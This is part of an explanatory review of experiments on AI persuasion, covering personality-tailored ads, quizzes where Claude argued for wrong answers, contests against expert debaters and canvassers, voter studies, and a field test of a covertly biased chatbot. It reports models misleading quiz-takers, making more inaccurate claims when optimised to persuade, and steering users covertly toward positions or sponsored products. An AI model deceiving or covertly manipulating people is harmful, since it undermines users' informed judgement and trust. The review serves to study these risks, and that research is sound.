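The critics had their own evidence. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write short ads and appeals for people with particular psychological traits. For example, they requested one iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Extraverts tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants, 30 of the 33 effects went in the expected direction, and 20 were statistically significant.

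Most of these comparisons don't show that tailoring beats a good generic message. If extraverts prefer an ad for extraverts to an ad for introverts, the matched ad may have attracted them or the mismatched ad may have put them off. Matz and colleagues say they can't tell which. Their comparison resembles the Oxford experiment's comparison of real and false attributes, where messages based on the real ones were also more persuasive on NATO.

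Only the last of the seven studies included generic ads. The researchers invited back 297 people who had already taken a personality test, picked the trait on which each person was most unusual, and had ChatGPT write that person an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. The Rome ad for careless, spontaneous people, for instance, told them to sleep in and forget about schedules. Participants who first saw a personalized Rome ad were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than those who first saw a generic one. When each person's answers to both ads were compared, the gap was $58. For the sneakers, the difference was not significant in either comparison.

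This is evidence that tailoring can help, but it comes from only one of two products. The researchers suggest that a trip offers more to personalize than a pair of shoes. Participants also said what they would pay but didn't actually pay it. In the preregistered study, each person saw one iPhone ad and one speech about climate change. People rated the matched versions as more effective but weren't willing to pay or donate significantly more.

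Matz and colleagues also measured persuasion differently from the Oxford experiment, mostly asking people how persuasive a message was rather than measuring their opinions on an issue. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also used ratings in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, where people rated real political ads from Facebook as more persuasive if the ads matched their openness to new experiences. Such ratings are only a proxy for persuasion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes charity experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

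### GPT-4 as a fellow partisan

A persuader can also adapt to its audience by sounding like one of them. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, a preregistered experiment with 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. GPT-4 wrote messages for and against three positions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. In some versions, it had to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, without naming the party.

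A message in the voice of the reader's own party was not significantly more persuasive than one with no role. It was 1.2 points more persuasive when it argued for a position (P = 0.26) and 1.3 points less persuasive when it argued against one (P = 0.24). It was more persuasive than a message in the other party's voice in two of the six cases, by 4.3 points on the claim that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points against vaccine mandates. Again, the difference may come from the mismatched voice making messages less persuasive.

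Readers identified the party GPT-4 was playing only 46% of the time, so the role-play may have been too subtle. The researchers had excluded explicit party cues, which other work has found to be persuasive.

GPT-4 without a role was nevertheless about 2 to 3 points more persuasive on average than eight political consultants who wrote messages from the same instruction. This comparison was not preregistered, and the advantage came from right-leaning positions. On left-leaning positions, GPT-4 and the consultants were about equal. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at defending views they didn't hold. The researchers checked whether the consultants' right-leaning messages were shorter, a possible sign of less effort, and found they weren't. The consultants also had to write in an unfamiliar format, without the colleagues or weeks of preparation that a campaign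 might give them.

### Why the results differ

The type of information used may partly explain the mixed findings, but it can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring ads to personality helped sell a trip to Rome but not a pair of sneakers. More information also doesn't necessarily produce a better message. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message for one person, so they used a single trait. Hackenburg and Margetts likewise found no significant difference between messages based on one attribute and messages based on nine.

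A conversation might offer more room for tailoring than a static message, though the corrected EPFL comparison was not significant. In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against the views of 3,681 Americans on immigration or on politics in schools, using a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background, or a six-turn conversation. All of these moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, except for one conversational style that barely changed opinions on immigration. The study was large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 points between the formats and found no clear ones. However, GPT-4 had the personal details in every persuasive conversation, so the study can't show what they add in that format. The experiments with 19 models and the covert experiment on r/changemyview also tested personalization, in conversations and in forum comments.

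The strength of the generic message also matters, because tailoring has to improve on it. GPT-4's generic messages moved people by 6 points on average in the Oxford experiment and matched or beat the consultants in the role-play experiment. The generic ads that Matz and colleagues used were probably easier to improve on, because they came from a weaker model given only a few words of instruction, such as "Write a short ad for a Nike Sneaker", with no request to be as persuasive as possible.

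Whether personalization helps may also depend on who writes the message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals by language models and humans in two studies, and personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of them. The paper attributes this to the writers, who addressed their own demographic group in the successful study but had the harder task of addressing several groups in the other. Appeals with false personalization did worse in both studies.

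Tailoring short political messages to a reader's demographics and party doesn't reliably make GPT-4 more persuasive, and any average benefit is probably smaller than a point or two. These experiments leave open whether psychological data or long conversations would do more, and the Rome result is a reason not to dismiss the idea. A campaign without voter data would lose little by sending everyone the same GPT-4 message, and might do worse if it tailored messages to guesses about voters that were often wrong.

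## Models against paid and expert persuaders

The people who debated GPT-4 in the EPFL study earned the same fee whether or not they convinced anyone, so GPT-4 may have beaten opponents who weren't trying very hard. Liu and colleagues therefore paid their human persuaders for success, and Hackenburg and colleagues recruited world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The models still won in both studies, but part of their lead seems to come from how much they can write in a few minutes.

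### Steering people through a quiz

In their May 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic already sold to the public. The revised version also covers DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model.

In the first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, common illusions and future events. Of the 888, 180 took the quiz alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz-takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

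An agreement scale can't show whether persuasion left someone better or worse informed, but a quiz can.

| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader to the right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed the persuader to the wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

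Claude led by 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer (interval 0.8 to 6.1) and by 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one (5.9 to 14.8). Following a persuader to the right answer should mean being correct, but the rows don't match exactly. The mismatch may come from the forecasting questions, whose answers nobody knew when the persuaders argued.

The 45.7% figure overstates how many people Claude misled, because people who took the quiz alone already got about 30% of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, roughly twice the 7.8-point drop caused by the human persuaders. Liu and colleagues conclude that the safeguards in these models didn't stop them from deliberately misleading people.

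As the researchers point out, people who were already right 70% of the time had less room to improve than to get worse. Human persuaders also got 85% of people to the right answer, which left Claude little room to do better. The results therefore don't necessarily show that Claude is especially good at arguing for falsehoods.

Persuaders argued for the right answer about half of the time, and their advice did not improve accuracy on average. Averaging the two accuracy rows gives 70.2% for people with a human persuader, the same as for people who took the quiz alone, and 68.8% for people with Claude, although Claude was the more skilled persuader.

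Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to roughly 4 by the tenth. The human persuaders didn't become less effective. Most of Claude's decline came when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz-takers who had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterward, down from 72.6%. After the same experience with a human persuader, compliance barely changed (60.0% and 59.1%).

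Quiz-takers may have caught Claude being wrong and stopped trusting it, or they may have tired of its style. A newer Claude model rated the chats and found more repetitive rhetorical features in Claude's messages than in the humans'. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, but the results are a reason to be careful about extrapolating from a single conversation to months of contact with the same chatbot.

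DeepSeek v3 did less well than Claude. Its overall lead over humans was not statistically significant (62.6% against 59.3%, P = 0.07), and it was significantly ahead only when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers reused the human results from the first experiment instead of recruiting new persuaders. They compared only the question types that both experiments shared.

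People also change their minds easily in a quiz, because few feel attached to their answer to a trivia question and giving it up has no social consequences.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on political opinions, where people have more reason to resist. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The persuaders were 295 humans and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work.

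The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. Persuaders and participants exchanged up to ten messages each, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

The human persuaders were much better prepared than the debaters in the EPFL study. The experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised live and could earn bonuses of £1,000. Some crowd workers had qualified by winning a four-round persuasion tournament. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations.

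The models were 5.9 points more persuasive than the canvassers (interval 4.3 to 7.5). The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group, so the models moved them by about 12.8. In the first experiment, the models were also more persuasive than the crowd workers and the debaters.

The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the model that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the model would have written at key moments. Even after coaching, the debaters were less persuasive than the models. More coaching might have closed the gap, but the debaters were already among the best in the world at a closely related task.

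Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the rules of their chat software may have slowed the human persuaders down. They disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who texts voters, by contrast, could paste in paragraphs that colleagues had polished for weeks. The researchers also note that a model that beats strangers may not beat someone the audience already knows and trusts.

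Other researchers can check the calculations but not most of the conversations. The team published 24 example transcripts and the measures it computed from the others. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow the team to share the rest, partly because they often contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

### What happened when the model had to slow down

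Models write much faster than people. To find out how much this matters, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version that matched the first experiment's debaters in message length (about 51 words) and reply time (about 92 seconds).

The delay was easy to impose, but the models didn't reliably follow instructions about length. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day, using the formula

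new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected. If the model has averaged 61 words halfway through, the new target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words, which brings the final average back to 51.

Coached debaters tied with this slowed-down model. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they learned from it both fell by almost 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell only about half as much.

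The researchers assigned participants at random, so they can attribute the loss of persuasiveness to the limits they imposed. They can't say which limits mattered, because the model responded more slowly, wrote less and made fewer claims all at the same time. Participants also found the slowed-down model 7.5 points more human-like. In the EPFL study, people who believed they were debating an AI agreed with it more, so seeming human could have made the model less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues can't check this because they never asked participants what they thought their partner was.

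The researchers' preferred explanation is that the models made more claims. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, human persuaders were 0.9 points less persuasive than the models (interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more). With the slowed-down model included, they were 1.4 points more persuasive. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second was close.

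This fits well with the idea that the claims caused the persuasion, but doesn't prove it. The 89% is based on averages for a small number of groups, and groups that made more claims also wrote more, replied faster and differed in other ways. The researchers had also instructed every model to supply information, because that strategy had worked best in earlier research. A model that told moving stories might not win, or might win for another reason.

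At the same speed and length, a model without coaching did as well as championship debaters with coaching, so the tie doesn't show that the models' only advantage is typing speed. A campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down, but the advantage should shrink where humans can deliver information faster, such as by speaking or sending prepared texts. These experiments were all in writing, and none tested this.

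The quiz study points in a similar direction. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. Liu and colleagues instead emphasize Claude's use of words that express total certainty, such as "completely" and "definitely". In their mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a measured feature, Claude led by 7.9 points. Words of certainty accounted for 1.4 of those points (interval 0.7 to 2.7) and the number of words for 4.8 (−1.4 to 10.9). Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the second is more than three times as large and too imprecise to confirm. DeepSeek used words of certainty more often than Claude and was less persuasive, so confident wording is at most part of the explanation.

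A model that debated human experts in *This House Debates AI* (2026) had a much smaller advantage. The debates were Oxford-style, with two sides arguing for and against a motion, and five raters judged each anonymized debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters by average score. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. This is consistent with the tie between coached debaters and the slowed-down model, although judging a debate from outside is different from having your own opinion challenged.

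### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus each participant gave to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

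According to the June 2026 version of the preprint, Claude raised donations by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence. The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective comes from these results. The November revision gives the figure as more than three times.

The difference of 10.8 pence is well supported (interval 6.4 to 15.1), but the ratio is not, because the interval for the canvassers runs from zero to 12.8 pence and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any large ratio. The ratio also compares increases over the control group, so if people in that group gave something too, the totals that Claude and the canvassers collected differed by a smaller factor.

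In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the researchers substantially overstate this result because the donations were fractions of a pound. This is a fair criticism of how far the result generalizes. The 22,583 donors to AppcoUK's earlier campaign gave about £36.50 each on average. Persuading someone to give up part of a bonus they received minutes ago is a different task, and the canvassers' experience may help less with it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the stakes as low and want future studies to test larger or recurring donations.

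It's also unclear why Claude did better. Participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about persuasion techniques, including techniques its instructions didn't mention. This could mean that Claude was good at all of them, or that people who liked the conversation gave high ratings throughout. The evidence about the number of claims comes from the experiments on opinions and may not apply to donations.

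In September 2026, the researchers invited all the participants to a follow-up survey, which they had not preregistered. A median of 10 months had passed since the first two experiments, and about five since the others. The effects of both the models and the humans had decayed substantially. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The timing of the conversation would matter a lot to a campaign that needs people to still agree on election day, and perhaps less to a charity that collects money on the spot.

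Linch estimates that current AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding attention. He gives more weight to how little influence AI persuasion seems to have had in the world than to the experiments. However, a lack of visible influence could mean that the models persuade poorly outside the lab, that few people have used them to persuade, or that nobody noticed when they did.

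### Why the average is close to zero

These wins seem to conflict with the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations between models and humans. Part of the reason is that their search for studies ended on 22 May 2025, although they published in December. The meta-analysis therefore includes the EPFL study and Liu's experiment with Claude, but not the experiments with expert persuaders. Of its 12 estimates, five come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven come from single texts rather than conversations. Even the EPFL study contributes one clear win for GPT-4 and one inconclusive result.

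Hölbling and colleagues' average difference is near zero, but individual studies can still favor either side. Their random-effects model assumes that the true difference varies from study to study and estimates its average. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that the true difference in a new study could easily be a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. The confidence interval around the average (−0.05 to 0.09) is much narrower because it describes only the uncertainty about the average itself.

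The volume of information might explain some of this variation. A person with enough time can fit as many facts into a 200-word text as a model can, so the model's speed matters little when each side writes a single text. In a live chat, the model can write far more than the person. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, models did worse relative to humans with single texts than in conversations, by 0.49 standard deviations. But this is the overfitted analysis in which GPT-3 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4. When they analysed format alone, the gap was 0.05 and not significant. The explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis is too small to test it.

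Adding the expert experiments would probably raise the average. But a charity that wants to know whether a chatbot would do better than its canvassers in a text chat would still learn more from the AppcoUK experiment, even though the sums were small.

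## Political conversations with thousands of people, and the effect in everyday use

The contests with expert persuaders covered ten British policy questions. Two larger studies appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* on what makes a model persuasive and one in *Nature* on whether a chatbot can change how people want to vote. In both, researchers recruited people online, assigned them a political conversation with a chatbot and measured shifts of several points in their views. Neither study tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In a field experiment released in November 2026, people used one that way for eight weeks, and their opinions hardly changed.

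### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, consisted of three preregistered experiments with British adults. Each participant talked for two to ten turns with a model that argued for one of 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. Participants had more than 91,000 of these conversations with 19 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025.

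The accepted manuscript gives 76,977 participants, but Simon, writing in September 2026, puts the number at more than 42,000. Some people had more than one conversation, so the manuscript's figure probably includes them more than once, and the lower figure is safer.

The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect, compared with the effect without it.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain | Gain in percent |
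|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Picking the best of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Picking the best of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Giving the model personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

The gain from computation comes from a straight line that the researchers fitted to 17 models:

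persuasive effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(computation used in training)

Each tenfold increase in training computation adds 1.59 points, so a model trained with 100 times as much gains about 3.2 points. The trend is most convincing for the open models, because the researchers gave all of them the same conversational training. Among the models that companies trained themselves, size made no reliable difference (0.3 points, interval −1.2 to 1.9). The companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so the researchers used outside estimates.

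Post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text, seems to matter more than size. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025. They are probably the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the predicted gain from 100 times as much computation. The difference probably comes from post-training, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the details, so nobody outside the company can tell which part of it made the model more persuasive, or whether OpenAI noticed the increase.

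The researchers also tried their own post-training. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This helped the open models much more than the commercial ones, perhaps because a commercial model's drafts resemble each other, so choosing among them makes less difference. Training a model to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations had no statistically significant effect (0.3 points, P = 0.23).

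The 51% gain from post-training reported in the abstract is the largest, and the averages in the table are lower. The most worrying result may be that the selection method made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards that OpenAI or Google build into their products wouldn't stop someone from doing this.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws people out and listens to them. This shows that models aren't good at these techniques in a text chat with a stranger, though people may still be.

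The study tested personalization by putting participants' own explanations of their views into the model's instructions, training models on data that included demographics and politics, and training the system that picks replies on the same data. These methods added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point in any experiment. Hackenburg and Margetts's smaller study could not have detected an effect this small, so the two results are compatible. A campaign would gain about five times as much from telling the model to use more facts as from personalization.

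### More claims and more mistakes

Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between the study's conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained. The persuasive version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

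Hackenburg and colleagues then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, counting anything above 50 as accurate. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups tended to do worse:

- When told to supply facts, the newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions.
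- GPT-4.5 dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
- The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older, less persuasive version.

Telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive (−0.7 points, P = 0.16). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims persuade people. Better evidence is that, across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. The false claims would then be a by-product of making so many claims, and a model that made as many true claims might be just as persuasive.

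The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, instructions, training and personalization. This combination would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average set-up. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. Nobody told the models to lie, but a conversation with that many inaccurate claims is hardly rational persuasion.

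### Voters in three countries

The *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, dealt with candidates instead of policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,000 American adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, Scientific American reported. They also explained their preference in writing. A chatbot received the explanation and then argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, for about six minutes. The team repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland before those countries' 2025 elections.

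According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards him. People who talked to a chatbot that agreed with them became more convinced. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report in Vanguard. When the researchers asked how people would vote that day, about one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland had switched, compared with about one in 25 in the United States.

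David Rand, a senior author of both December studies, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect". He also warned AFP that voting intentions aren't votes. The shifts may have been larger in Canada and Poland partly because people there knew the candidates less well. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which information persuaded voters more when they knew less about the candidate, and most Americans already knew a lot about Trump by 2024. But three elections that differed in many other ways are too few to test this explanation.

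About a third of the American shift remained a month later. Rand told AFP that around half of the British shift remained, which seems high if he meant the *Science* study, where the share was closer to 40%. He said effects that last a month are comparatively rare in social science.

When the researchers didn't let the chatbot use facts and evidence, its persuasive power fell by more than half, PsyPost reported. Most of the claims they checked were accurate, but chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. Rand attributes this to models reproducing patterns in their training data, since right-leaning content online tends to be less accurate. This is still a guess, because the experiment didn't test the cause. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that the inaccuracies appeared even though the models had instructions to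 stay truthful.

Participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and the Nature Asia summary concludes that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

### A chatbot that argued quietly for eight weeks

People in these studies talked about politics because researchers assigned them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot can persuade people without such an assignment. The preregistered experiment randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

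| | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The single open conversation had more than ten times the measured effect of the eight weeks of quiet persuasion. If the three groups were about the same size, chance could shift the eight-week result by almost 0.09 in either direction, so the true effect could be zero and is unlikely to be much above 0.12, which is a third of the effect of the open conversation.

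The open conversation persuaded these participants, and its effect fits the earlier survey experiments. So they probably weren't unusually stubborn, even though the quiet chatbot didn't persuade them.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. One way to write the argument is

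average effect on everyone = share of people who hear the argument × effect on those who hear it

In a survey experiment, close to 100% of participants discuss politics with the chatbot. In everyday use, the share depends on what people want to talk about, and most people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy.

The same formula shows why 0.034 is hard to interpret. If the quiet arguments worked as well as the open conversation, only about 9% of the group needed to hear them to produce this average. If everyone heard them, they must have been about a tenth as effective. Which explanation is right doesn't affect the estimate of how much a secretly biased chatbot would have shifted public opinion over those eight weeks, because that depends only on the average. But it matters a lot for predicting effects elsewhere. If the effect was small because the topic rarely came up, a chatbot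 could shift opinion far more on a topic that comes up all the time.

Other experiments make low exposure the likelier explanation, though they don't prove it. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, citing the news agency dpa, describes a study in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with help from a biased AI system. Their views moved towards the system's position, and warning them about the bias before or after the task made no difference. Participants didn't debate the AI, but the task guaranteed that these issues came up.

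Chatbots can also influence what people choose when they shop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a sponsored product 61.2% of the time when the chatbot actively promoted it, compared with 20% by chance. When the chatbot placed sponsored products without trying to persuade people, the rate was 22.4% to 26.8%. Few users noticed that the chatbot was steering them. People are less attached to a product they haven't bought than to a political opinion, so the size of this effect is weak evidence about political persuasion.

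The quiet chatbot is also unlikely to have failed because it hid its intentions. In a preregistered experiment with 1,500 British adults, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the most effective instructions from the *Science* study and found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, found no detectable loss of persuasiveness when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (−1.8 points, interval −6.1 to 2.5). Neither study found evidence that disclosure makes a chatbot more persuasive.

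However, hiding an attempt to persuade might also weaken it. *Just the Facts* found that persuasion dropped sharply when the AI could not use evidence and counterarguments. A chatbot that has to stay unnoticed can't easily put 25 facts about tax policy into an answer about a recipe, so it may have to leave out the material that makes these models persuasive.

### What the field experiment can't rule out

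The experiment covered one economic policy. People might be easier to influence on subjects they know little about, such as a new technology or an obscure local candidate, or on subjects they regularly ask a chatbot for advice about, such as health or personal finance. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to vaccinate a child has already raised the topic and may read no other answer.

A determined campaign also wouldn't wait for the topic to come up. It could text voters, run ads that invite people to chat, or pay for replies on social media. The field experiment tested a different but also realistic threat, in which a company (or someone who has gained control of its chatbot) secretly biases a general-purpose assistant. Kalla's argument about forcing users is strong against that threat but weaker against campaigns that seek people out, although those campaigns have to persuade people to reply.

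People may use the same assistant for years, so its effects could accumulate. Suppose that the quiet chatbot adds the same small push every month and that 40% of it is left a month later, roughly as in the *Science* study. If the remainder keeps fading at that rate, the total levels off at about 0.04 standard deviations. If the remaining 40% is permanent, the total reaches about 0.13 after a year and continues to grow. In the follow-up to the expert experiments, effects had decayed substantially after five to ten months, which supports the first scenario. Nobody has run a field experiment long enough to be sure.

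The timing of the measurement might also favor the open conversation, but it can't explain most of the gap. The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, while the effects of some of the quiet arguments may have had weeks to fade. Even if the open conversation's effect faded as much in a month as the effects in the *Science* study did, it would still be about 0.13 to 0.15, around four times that of the quiet chatbot.

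The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an attitude scale may also miss changes in behaviour. I would be surprised if a chatbot changed how people voted on a policy without changing their views on it, but the experiment doesn't rule that out.

A small average effect can matter if it applies to many people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics. A shift of one percentage point is enough to decide a close election. For chatbots to cause such a shift, the true effect would have to be about one point rather than zero, and a single actor would have to push all those users in the same direction without anyone noticing. Rival chatbots biased in opposite directions would partly cancel each other out.

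### Why persuasion by AI is hard to see in the world

If a short chat can move opinions by 10 points, the results might be visible by now, since the models have been available for years. Tadepalli and Linch both take the apparent absence of such results seriously as evidence. The price of political persuasion supports Simon's view that attention is the bottleneck. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, including Kalla, that a persuaded voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. The saving is useful but small given how little it costs to generate the text, because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

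During the 2026 US midterm campaigns, Marty Santalucia of the Democratic firm Vector Political said in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that his company had sent more than 3 million text messages and had more than 35,000 conversations with voters, or about one conversation for every 86 texts. Santalucia presented this as a success, and it may be one for a campaign that wants to hear from voters.

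If every one of these conversations worked as well as those in the American part of the *Nature* study, where one person in 25 switched, about 1,400 people would change their voting intention. If a third of the effect lasted a month, fewer than 500 would still hold the new intention by then. The real number could easily be lower, since people can stop answering a text, or higher, if those who reply are unusually open to persuasion. A few hundred votes might decide a single close race for a state legislature, but would not be noticeable in the results if spread over many races.

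Campaign chatbots are also not built for maximum persuasion. Santalucia described his firm's system as an AI trained to deep canvass, one of the techniques that did worse in the *Science* study than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos.ai sells a similar service, told CBS News that its chatbot discusses only material the campaign has supplied. This should reduce invented claims, but it probably also limits how many facts the chatbot can use and therefore how persuasive it is.

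Election results are poor evidence either way. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026) reported that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent more than $187 million on nearly 300 AI-generated ads and that the Democrats then won by a landslide. But the ads were videos, which viewers often found absurd, and had little in common with a nine-minute conversation. Nobody knows how the election would have gone without them. If the ads had moved opinion one point towards the Republicans, the Democrats would still have won, and observers would have reached the same conclusion.

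The evidence on foreign influence campaigns is more direct, because researchers can see who responds to them. The network analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from accounts in their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that most small operations are likely to fail to reach anyone. Persuasion in Kalla's study was probably also limited by how often the argument reached anyone.

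Attention is a less convincing explanation for places where people already argue about politics and read what strangers write. An AI account there doesn't have to persuade anyone to start a conversation, and if it passes for a person, its influence looks like ordinary debate. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that some operations might come to light only much later, and that their targets have reasons to keep quiet. The amount of AI persuasion that investigators have found so far is therefore a lower limit, and the true amount could be much higher. The r/changemyview experiment, for example, ran for months before its users learned of it.

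## The covert experiment on r/changemyview

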